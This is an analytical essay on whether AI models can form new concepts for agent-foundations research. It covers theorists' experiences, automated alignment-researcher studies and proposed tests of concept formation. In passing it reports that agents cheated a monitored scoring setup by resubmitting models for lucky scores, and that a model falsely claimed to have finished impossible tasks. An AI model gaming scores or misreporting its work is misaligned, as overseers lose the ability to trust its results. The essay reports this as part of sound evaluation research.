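Unlike physicists, researchers in agent foundations mostly can't check a new quantity against measurements, so the direct evidence on whether AI helps them comes from their own reports about their work. The accounts below describe models as useful assistants, and none credits a model with a new definition or an impossibility result.

### What theorists say about working with models

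Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, studies the ideal learning agent AIXI. In early 2025 Wyeth argued that language models had proved no theorem anyone cared about and made no new connection in any science. By late 2025 Wyeth thought the reasoning behind this argument was not holding up well, because models had improved further than expected. Wyeth had still not seen a very convincing original insight from a language model, however. In 2026 Wyeth lost a bet about Claude Opus 4.6's score on a measure of long software tasks, came to expect very capable AI soon, and turned to research likely to give results sooner.

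The proofs of May to November 2026 have made Wyeth's remark about theorems out of date. It is harder to judge whether the remark about insights still holds, because the bet concerned software, and someone can become much more impressed by what models can do without having seen one produce a new concept.

A more detailed account comes from an answer to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a question posted on LessWrong in March 2026 about whether anyone was using models to search for insights and not just to prove theorems. The respondent, presumably John Wentworth, said that his colleague David Lorell was trying to hand part of their work to a language model at least once a day. He said the models were most useful as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combined a few such facts into a technically dense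 but conceptually simple proof. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", producing sentences that sounded relevant but didn't make sense.

That is better evidence than most, because the pair tried often, on problems they understood well. But it describes the models of early 2026. In later comments, someone asked whether Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol were any different. The reply was that this was not yet known, although both were clearly better at what earlier models had already done fairly well, and that testing was continuing. The person who asked had noticed no significant difference, but admitted to having become lazy about testing.

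### A theory of self-trust, written with AI help

*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), posted in October, shows in more detail how a theorist and a model can divide the work. Its author wrote it in a research training programme, mentored by Richard Ngo, to understand agents who fail to coordinate with their future selves even though their preferences never change.

For example, suppose someone can train or rest on each of two days. Training on both days is worth 10, training on only one is worth −1, and resting on both is worth 0. The person plans to rest on both days, whatever happens. Neither day's self can gain by training alone, because the other day's self rests. The person is stuck at 0 because they lack self-trust.

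Game theorists call a set of plans a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can gain by changing their whole plan. The resting plan isn't one, because the player would gain 10 by changing both days. The post calls it a *time-slice Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no single moment's self can gain by changing its own action in the situations that actually arise.

A stricter test applies the same condition to every situation, including those that never arise. The resting plan fails this test because, if the first day's self had trained, the second day's self would get 10 by training too, but −1 by resting. The post proves that a plan that passes cannot be improved by changing many days at once either. If such a change did help, we could assume it affected only finitely many days, because payoffs far in the future hardly matter. Because the plan passes the test, changing only the last of those days doesn't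 help, so we can undo that change without loss. Repeating this for each earlier day brings us back to the original plan, which must therefore have been at least as good.

The theorem is standard, and the author says that the proof follows published ones. Players who can change their whole plan have fewer equilibria than players whose decisions at each moment are tested separately and only in situations that arise, but more than players whose decisions are tested separately in every situation. The second result confuses the author because players who coordinate better with themselves should be able to escape poor equilibria, so one might expect them to have fewer.

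For example, a country may deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, even though retaliating would only increase its own losses. This can be a Nash equilibrium, but it fails the stricter test because the country, once attacked, would rather not retaliate.

The author's tentative answer is a new definition, the *decision point*, which is a set of situations across which a player acts as a single unit, choosing whatever gives the best outcome in a privileged few of them. For example, a country that makes a credible threat accepts a worse outcome in the situations after an attack to get a better one in those where nobody attacks. The author acknowledges that the definition doesn't yet explain which sets of situations a player can reasonably treat as a unit.

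The post ends with a statement about the use of Claude Opus 5.5, which makes it possible to say roughly who did what:

| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The author, with Ngo as mentor |
| Finding and analysing earlier research | Opus 5.5 "extensively", with the author |
| Defining equilibria between moments | Already known, though little studied |
| Proving the theorem about longer changes | Already known; the author adapted the proof |
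| Drafting parts of the mathematics | Opus 5.5, after which the author reviewed and substantially rewrote them |
| Defining decision points | The author |

The author did the steps of the deconfusion result that add a concept. The idea of treating an agent's moments as players also came from people. *Agents can get stuck in self distrusting equilibria*, apparently an earlier post by the same author, defines a version of Nash equilibrium across time and credits Ngo with significant contributions to the ideas.

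The division may be less clean than it looks in the table. A model that helps someone understand the literature also affects which ideas seem natural to them, and neither may be able to identify afterwards where a definition came from. Still, the author had good reason to be frank about the model's part, and the statement describes an experience close to Lorell's, but with better drafting.

### Automated researchers with something to measure

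AI agents have done much more in another part of alignment, reducing known kinds of bad behaviour in models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to make small open models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

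For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent reads the survey and the results so far, and proposes a way to train the model.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method, before any result exists.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
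4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the result and posts it where all five agents can see it.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares by taking their geometric mean, which rewards methods that work on every benchmark. A method that closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 33%, while one that closes 90%, 90% and 0% scores zero. The agents also had to avoid significantly damaging the model's general abilities.

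Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents succeeded on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours per idea. Each researcher had at least a year of experience in technical safety work and a paper on one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

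Chen and colleagues stress that the contest was uneven. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's abilities intact, probably in large part because the researchers had only one try.

In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so these agents didn't seem to need an experienced person to tell them where to begin within a well-defined problem.

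### Why this is weak evidence about deconfusion

The agents didn't have to define the behaviors they were trying to reduce. People had already defined sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth, and had built benchmarks for it. The study defines deception as stating something the model "privately knows to be false". What it means for a model to know something privately is a good example of a question that needs deconfusion, and Chen and colleagues list eliciting a model's hidden knowledge among the hard-to-supervise problems that their method doesn't address. The agents could still make progress on deception because they could use a benchmark without answering that question.

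The methods were also mostly familiar. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the literature survey cut the sycophancy score from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this was a single run. Relying on the literature is sensible for an engineering problem, but an agent that does well by refining published ideas may have little to build on where the literature is confused.

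Chen and colleagues pushed the agents towards less familiar ideas by accepting only proposals that another model rated as novel. On a 100-point scale, the winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. In a separate test using simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The agents' proposals were therefore conventional partly because of what people asked for. But people still had to supply the benchmarks and simulated conversations used to test the novel ideas.

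In an earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, people had also invented both the problem and the measure. Agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, they achieved an impressive "performance gap recovered" of 0.97, where 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

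Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, use the same measure as an example of what agents would contribute at a later stage of automation. In their account, AI systems at the early stage optimise against targets that people set, and they come up with new research paradigms and measures like this one only at the later stage. Both Anthropic studies belong to the early stage.

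For future work, Chen and colleagues suggest going further, with a system that takes a few examples of a newly discovered failure and builds a realistic test for it. Building such a test would be close to explication and could go wrong in the same way, by measuring the wrong thing.

### Why theorists have so little to report

Perhaps models lack the ability to do this work. Lorell's daily attempts support that for the models of early 2026. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, thinks that AI can already help brainstorm ways to formalise a vague concern, but can't replace the human judgment needed to tell whether a formalisation captures the right concern. Africa thinks this is unlikely to change before about September 2027. If so, models can do roughly what HR did with integer sequences, which was to supply candidates for people to choose from.

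But similar assessments in mathematics went out of date within months. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced the idea that impressed Rajagopal soon after Lorell's models had proved useless for anything novel. Rajagopal's problem was exactly stated, though, so the task may explain the difference as much as the model does. The March account isn't enough to conclude that December's models can't do better.

Few people are in a position to try, either. One answer to the LessWrong question quotes a survey of the field from the previous year, which names eight researchers in agent foundations and lists ten recent pieces of work. Wyeth wrote or co-wrote four of the ten, and Alex Altair wrote two. The survey gives only a sample, but Chen and colleagues recruited more than three times as many people as it names just for their human baseline. AIXI Labs, the non-profit that Wyeth founded in 2026, has a core team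 of three.

The people best placed to try also have reasons to work on other things. The person who asked the LessWrong question suspected that theoretical work was too slow to matter if powerful AI was close, and that public warnings were more urgent. Wyeth changed plans for a similar reason. Agent foundations also has few precisely stated problems of the kind that AI companies work through in mathematics, so nobody can quickly test a new model on the whole subject.

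However, the small size of the field can't explain everything. The few people who know these problems best use models regularly, and Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs only about $4 an hour to run. If a current model could easily produce a good definition of agency, one of these people would have had a fair chance of finding it.

Researchers would also have to recognise a good new framework if an AI proposed one. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish *crisp* tasks, where experts can reliably tell whether an answer is right, from *fuzzy* ones, where they can't. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Physicists, for instance, believed for much of the nineteenth century that light needed a medium, the aether, to travel through. Experiments eventually corrected them, but a researcher with a new definition of "agent" may have no such experiment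 to run. A chapter title in Patel's *Grant Sanderson*, a July 2026 interview about AI and mathematics, suggests that verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

Poor judgment can also lead people to accept bad concepts. Companies train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. Chen and colleagues' agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts even with a monitor reading their code, most often by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. A theorist who asks for a definition of "optimization" may be asking for something that doesn't exist, and would find it much harder than a programmer to tell that the answer was empty.

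*Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests having automated researchers do experiments on methods of evaluation. They could study, for example, how well people can supervise work they don't fully understand, and the results might help people judge more theoretical work.

Success is easier to recognise on some problems than on others. For the shutdown button problem, anyone could check a model's proposal against the five desiderata and the counterexamples to utility indifference, and Lean could check an impossibility proof once people had agreed on the formal statement. If the strongest models failed at this problem after a long and serious attempt, that would be much better evidence that they lack some ability than disappointing conversations about what an agent is.

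## How the ability to form concepts could be tested

Theorists' reports about working with models are hard to interpret, partly because nobody defined success beforehand. Defining it requires a way to tell good concepts from bad ones, which researchers have looked for in the history of science, expert opinion and what later happens to an idea.

| Test | What the system receives | What people measure | Main weakness |
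|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | Data and terms that predate a known concept | Whether it reaches that concept | The answer may be in its training data, or in the way people prepared the task |
| Historical cut-off | Training text from before a certain date | Whether it reaches later discoveries | Later text leaks in, and old text is scarce |
| Birch test | Ideally, nothing that people chose | Whether experts understand its conjecture and work on it | It covers only conjectures, and favours those that stay unproved |
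| Blind expert judgement | A request for ideas, or ideas to compare | Which ideas experts prefer | Experts often disagree |
| Uptake | Anything | Later use by other people | It can take decades, and fame affects it |

### Rediscovery

A known concept is a convenient target because people already agree that it is good. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* uses one because, it argues, what makes a new idea interesting is very hard to spot and impossible to define. Its target is the Euler characteristic, V − E + F, together with a second way of calculating it. The mathematician Michael Harris had proposed a similar challenge, giving a program Euclid's axioms and seeing whether it rediscovered this quantity.

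The system received surfaces made of triangles, each described by two tables. One records which vertices each edge joins, and the other records which edges surround each triangle. The system also had some linear algebra. Write r₁ and r₂ for the ranks of the two tables, where a table's rank is the number of its rows that aren't combinations of the others. The second route goes through three numbers:

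- b₀ = V − r₁, the number of separate pieces
- b₁ = E − r₁ − r₂, which is twice the number of holes for an ordinary closed surface
- b₂ = F − r₂, which is 1 for a single closed surface with an inside and an outside

A tetrahedron has 4 vertices, 6 edges and 4 faces, and both ranks are 3, so b₀, b₁ and b₂ are 1, 0 and 1. A ring-shaped surface can be made from 14 triangles with 7 vertices and 21 edges. Its ranks are 6 and 13, so b₀, b₁ and b₂ are 1, 2 and 1. The ranks cancel in the sum b₀ − b₁ + b₂, so it always equals V − E + F, which is 2 for the tetrahedron and 0 for the ring.

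The system found both definitions and related them. The team then removed parts of the system in turn, and the results support their claim that the combination of conjecturing, doubting and proving mattered. But the system started with tables that mathematicians took more than a century after Euler to arrive at. Anyone who prepares a rediscovery test already knows the answer, and it is very hard to avoid putting some of it into the input.

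A language model's training data may also describe the discovery the model is supposed to make, so it could recall the answer instead of working it out. Researchers can rename the terms, as Kasaura and colleagues did with their topology definitions, but this only partly solves the problem. A model may still recognise the structure, and renaming also removes meaning that a scientist of the time could have used.

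Another option is to test models on invented worlds, which have no literature for a model to remember. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) invented unfamiliar physical frameworks and fixed the plan for each test in advance. A model has to infer the laws, formulate them, make predictions and review the result. However, the inventor of a world still decides which concepts will be useful in it, much as the people who built AI-Newton's simulations designed them so that mass could be discovered.

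Researchers can also test a model on results that are newer than its training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) did this with chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and counted an output as a discovery only if it exactly matched the recorded formula or change. First Proof used unpublished problems for the same purpose. Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American (*Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*) that First Proof was a much better experiment than any he had seen. Neither method transfers easily to concepts. Exact matching doesn't work for definitions because a definition can take many equivalent forms. Unpublished definitions that experts already know to be good are rare, because people who have one usually publish it.

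### Models that have read only old texts

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has suggested asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* says this kind of question motivated talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters whose training text stops at 1930.

The training cutoff matters. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent in 1907, so it could be in the training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff. Deriving the rest of general relativity would still be very impressive, but it wouldn't be the jump to a new premise that Zahavy thinks language models can't make. A test of that jump would need training data that ends before 1907.

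Keeping later text out of the training data is also hard. GPT-1900 is meant to learn only from text written by 1900, but the developer's page for a cleaner version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, says the standard version includes some later data. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes further training in which the model had to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for the photoelectric effect, black-body radiation and radioactive decay. The v6 model scored 0.58 on the developer's physics evaluation, and a later version did better. V6 seems to descend from the standard model, so some of its score may come from later text. Whoever chose the three observations also knew that they would overturn existing theories. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results and could not know which ones would do that.

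Checking for leaks is a research problem in itself. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, measuring how much a description of each event surprised the model and whether the model could recall the event. Surprise began to rise around the cut-off, as expected if later text had been kept out. But the paper notes that a correct answer about an earlier event could still come from a modern account that had slipped into the training data.

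*Lüshi-1840* (2026), which concerns a model of classical Chinese with a cut-off at 1840, casts more doubt on the surprise measure. When the researchers tried the measure on year-by-year histories, surprise also rose in models whose training text didn't end in 1840, including one trained on a collection that contained the test history. A rise in surprise is therefore poor evidence that a cut-off has worked.

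*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model trained only on Earth-centred astronomy texts occasionally produced fragments about a moving Earth, but no coherent reasoning towards a Sun-centred system. According to the paper, this result neither shows nor rules out that a model could reach such a system.

Failures like this one are weak evidence because the models are so limited. Talkie's developers estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 couldn't do research-level physics even with the modern literature in its training data, so if its historical equivalent failed to find relativity, that would be little evidence about the abilities of the systems of December 2026. A success would be very strong evidence, provided people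 could rule out a leak.

### The Birch test

In the autumn of 2023, mathematicians and physicists at a programme in Cambridge watched a recorded lecture by Bryan Birch. Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had used an early computer in the 1960s to find the pattern behind one of the great open conjectures about elliptic curves. Yang-Hui He recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that the group then proposed, half-jokingly, a standard for discoveries by AI. He's earlier review, *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery* (2024), gives a strict version with three requirements:

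- *Automatic.* The AI makes the discovery entirely by itself.
- *Interpretable.* The result is precise, and a mathematician can't tell it from one by a human colleague.
- *Non-trivial.* Human experts find it worth working on.

According to He, no major AI conjecture had passed the test by autumn 2026. His own neural network predicted numerical properties of certain geometric spaces very accurately, but it fails the second requirement because it suggested no theorem or idea. AI also helped find some unstable solutions to equations for fluids, but these fail the first requirement because experts steered the search. Murmurations also fail the first requirement, though they easily meet the third.

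DeepMind's result about knots fails the third requirement because the team proved it themselves, but that seems the wrong verdict. In 2021, a conjecture that its discoverers could prove was perhaps likely to be shallow, but AI systems now prove statements that experts had failed to prove for decades. On He's reading, a system that proposed an excellent conjecture and proved it the same day would fail the requirement, because it would leave experts with nothing to work on.

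The first requirement is hard in another way because, as *Mathematics* (2025) explains, it forbids people to choose the data, the literature or the algorithm. Few human mathematicians could meet it either, since most got their first problems from a supervisor. Recording who made each choice, as the comparison of the knot project with PatternMiner did, would be more informative than a single pass or fail.

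The test is also designed for conjectures, so a system with a fixed vocabulary could pass it by proposing a deep statement about primes without forming a concept.

Das (2026), in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, tries to replace the experts in the third requirement with a calculation. A program turns each statement into a list of numbers and measures how far a new conjecture lies from a cluster of well-known ones, in units based on the cluster's spread. For example, if each statement were a single number and the known conjectures averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a new one at 16 would be three units away. But nonsense can also be far from everything known, and Das suggests using the same measure as a signal that a statement may be wrong.

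### A good concept among many bad ones

These tests examine one candidate at a time, but AI systems can produce thousands. One chapter of Patel's March 2026 interview *Terence Tao* is about how anyone would notice a new unifying concept in "heaps of AI slop".

Tao draws a comparison with Johannes Kepler, who spent years on a beautiful theory that the planets' orbits fit around the five regular solids. The theory was off by about 10%, which Kepler could discover only because Tycho Brahe had spent decades making observations ten times more precise than any before. Tao thinks people celebrate new ideas and forget that they need an equal amount of verification, "otherwise it's slop". He doubts that a shortage of hypotheses is holding science back now.

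Several independent checks can pick out the good definitions from a mostly bad set, but only if each check is reasonably accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system proposes 10,000 definitions, of which 100 are good, and a judge accepts 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The judge accepts 80 good definitions and 990 bad ones, so only about 7% of those accepted are good. A second judge who is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes would cut this to 64 good and 99 bad, and a third such judge would cut it to about 51 good and 10 bad.

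Uzunoglu and colleagues model the unproved statements that a system might plausibly make. If a share p of the statements it produces is true, it will make p/(1 − p) discoveries for every falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood if p is a half, and one per nine falsehoods if p is a tenth. A more cautious system can improve this ratio by producing only statements that are nearly certain, but those add least to what people know.

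A test can also accept a definition that has no content. In physics, a good simplified description of a complicated system should predict its own future without the details it leaves out. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried a description that represents every possible state as zero. It predicts its own future perfectly, because the answer is always zero, and it passed this test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. When a description also had to preserve some measurements chosen beforehand, the all-zero description failed every time. In a separate set of constructed examples, the two requirements together accepted all 24 real simplifications and none of 72 empty ones. Anyone who scores definitions should first measure how well a definition with no content scores.

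Patel raises the harder problem that good ideas can fail good checks. Copernicus used circular orbits, and his system predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. A judge who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. Patel thinks it survived through a mixture of judgement and rules of thumb that nobody can yet describe, let alone build into an AI system's training.

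### Blind expert judgement

One way to capture such judgement is to ask the people who have it. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues had language researchers write research ideas and then review human and machine ideas without knowing which were which. A similar test for concepts would mix definitions written by people and by models. Its value would depend on whether experts agree about what is good. In alignment, the best evidence on that comes from *TASTE*, a benchmark published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026.

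TASTE tests whether a model can tell which of two safety research proposals experts would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, four for each question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also used each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs.

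The researchers' first reactions agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Keeping only confident judgements made after discussion raised this to 68%. For the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match the recorded preference 77% of the time. Some disagreements came from misreading, but more came from different views of what would work and what matters. Anthropic explains that human judgement has to serve as the truth for the tasks hardest to verify, so the team looked for cases where people agree.

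The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the recorded preferences 60% of the time. That sounds like a little judgement, but the benchmark is small. If a model guesses on n independent pairs, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

which for 92 pairs is 0.052, or about 5 percentage points. A score of 60% is therefore less than two standard errors above chance. One guesser would do that well about 3% of the time, but if 19 models all guessed independently, the best of them would score about 60% on average. The pairs aren't really independent either, since they come from only 50 proposals and one researcher set 38 of the 92 preferences, and this makes the true uncertainty larger.

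One sign that Fable 5's score was more than luck is that it rose as the model spent more effort on reasoning. It went from 48% to 60% in the first format, and from 46% to 58% in a second format where the model scored proposals one at a time. Of the models that Baig and colleagues tested in this way, only Fable 5 improved in both formats. But both formats used the same small set of pairs, so the second rise is not independent confirmation of the first.

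The gap between models and people is probably real, although the figure for people is also uncertain. It could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs the limit of ten removed. A reader of the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither side had a proper chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

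TASTE measures judgement of four-month experimental projects, so its results may not apply to judging new concepts. Baig and colleagues selected proposals partly for their similarity to ones people had written. They found that this improved quality but reduced novelty, so proposals built on unfamiliar ideas were less likely to be included. Experts initially agreed only 53% of the time about ordinary projects, and they would presumably agree no more often about a strange new definition of "agent".

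People also can't easily hand the judging to models. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, list ten criteria for a system that discovers mathematics by itself, including that it proposes new definitions. They had Claude, Gemini and GPT models rate several earlier systems. Two of the three models rated Graffiti as failing the definitions criterion and one rated it as meeting it, although this is a question of fact about a well-documented program.

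### Uptake

Evaluators can wait to see how useful a new concept proves instead of relying on first impressions. Barkeshli and colleagues would count a concept as a discovery if it helps solve an open problem, or if it opens up many new directions and so gets used often. They suggest measuring use by tracking citations.

Parv Mahajan and colleagues tried something similar in *TastyBench*, a benchmark for research taste. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, a post about the same work, explains that they counted each paper's citations over time and fitted a straight line to the counts. A paper with 4 citations after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three has a "citation velocity" of 6 a year. Leading models were bad at predicting which of two papers would have the higher velocity, but the team suspected that the measure was flawed.

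Citations are an unreliable measure of a definition's quality because they depend on how many people work on the subject and who published the paper. A survey of agent foundations listed only eight researchers, so an excellent definition in that field might get fewer citations in ten years than a routine result about language models gets in a month. If a famous AI company announced a definition, thousands of people would look at it regardless of its quality.

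Uptake can also be very slow. Aristarchus put the Sun at the centre about 1,800 years before Copernicus did. Kepler published his third law in 1619, and Newton explained it in 1687. *Proof of Time* avoids part of the wait by freezing the evidence available at a past date and having models forecast what happened next, including citations, awards and changes in what researchers work on. This tests whether a model can recognise a promising idea, but evaluators still have to wait to find out whether the model's own ideas are any good.

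AI systems could shorten the wait to see whether a concept is useful by using it themselves, because their use takes hours to measure instead of decades. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest giving a system one large class of problems, such as deciding whether randomly chosen equations have whole-number solutions, and checking whether it gets better at solving them as it develops concepts. They also imagine a society of AI mathematicians that document the concepts they find useful.

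### An illustrative test for deconfusion

The following test is an invented illustration. It combines desiderata, which served as the answer key for logical induction, with use by a second system:

1. People who know an informal notion well write down its desiderata and some test cases, before any AI system sees them.
2. The system receives the notion and a few of the desiderata. The rest stay hidden.
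3. It writes a definition. It may also argue that one of the desiderata is mistaken or conflicts with another.
4. Judges who don't know where the definition came from check it against the hidden desiderata, using Lean where the statements are exact enough.
5. A second AI system tries new problems with the definition in hand. A copy of it tries the same problems with only the informal notes.

Take the notion of how strongly something optimizes, which Soares could not explain without risk of talking nonsense. Suppose a process could have ended in any of several outcomes, each with a score for how desirable it is. The system learns that reaching a better outcome should give a higher value, and that anyone should be able to calculate the value from the scores. Four definitions it might consider are:

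- *Gain*: the score reached, minus the average score of all the outcomes.
- *Rarity*: −log₂ of the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, a measure that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2008. Reaching the best of 8 outcomes gives −log₂(1/8) = 3.
- *Adjusted rarity*: the same, minus the average rarity of a random choice, which is about 1.09 for 8 outcomes.
- *Empty*: always zero.

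| Hidden desideratum | Gain | Rarity | Adjusted rarity | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every score changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing at random gives zero on average | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reaching the best of 1,000 outcomes always counts for more than the best of 10 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl gets a low value | No | No | No | Yes |
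| Total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The empty definition ties for first place. Only the desideratum about better outcomes rules it out, and the system already had that one. Judges should therefore check a definition against every desideratum and run some empty definitions through the test before trusting any score.

The last desideratum is the most informative. If lower places in the bowl score better, the ball reaches the best outcome, just as a clever machine might, and no formula that uses only the outcomes and their scores can distinguish the two. A system would have to use other information, such as what would happen if someone put an obstacle in the way, and that is closer to building a framework than to composing a definition. The system might also answer that the ball does optimize a little. Some theorists would agree, and the judges would then have to decide whether to revise the definition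 or the desideratum.

For the second part of the score, the new problems could describe small simulated machines and animals, and the solver could predict which of them will still reach their usual outcome after someone blocks the usual route. A program can check every answer. If the solver gets 55% of 200 problems right with the definition and 40% without it, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the 15-point improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. People should write the problems after the system has submitted its definition, and the solver without the definition should receive other notes of the same length, so that hints or extra text alone can't explain the improvement.

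A real test would need a notion with no published answer. Rarity doesn't qualify, because any current model could have read about it. The test would also need many such notions, because a single success might be luck.

Even then, people would have done the first two steps of a deconfusion project, noticing the confusion and writing the desiderata. The scores would also be weak evidence of whether the definition helps people. Another AI system might make excellent use of a 40-page definition that no person can follow. The Indian Express reports an October 2026 lecture in which Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, useful mainly for guiding exploration, and argued that what people learn from failed attempts can be worth more than the solution. A score based on solved problems would not measure what people learn this way.

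The test would disadvantage the most radical ideas most. If Ptolemaic astronomers had written the desiderata and the new problems had been to predict planetary positions, Copernicus would have lost. The test would also miss cases where the right response to a muddled notion is to stop using it, as sometimes happens. Soares, for example, suspected that his own questions about what it takes to reason about reality were confused. A system that showed why and offered better questions would have nothing to submit in step 3.
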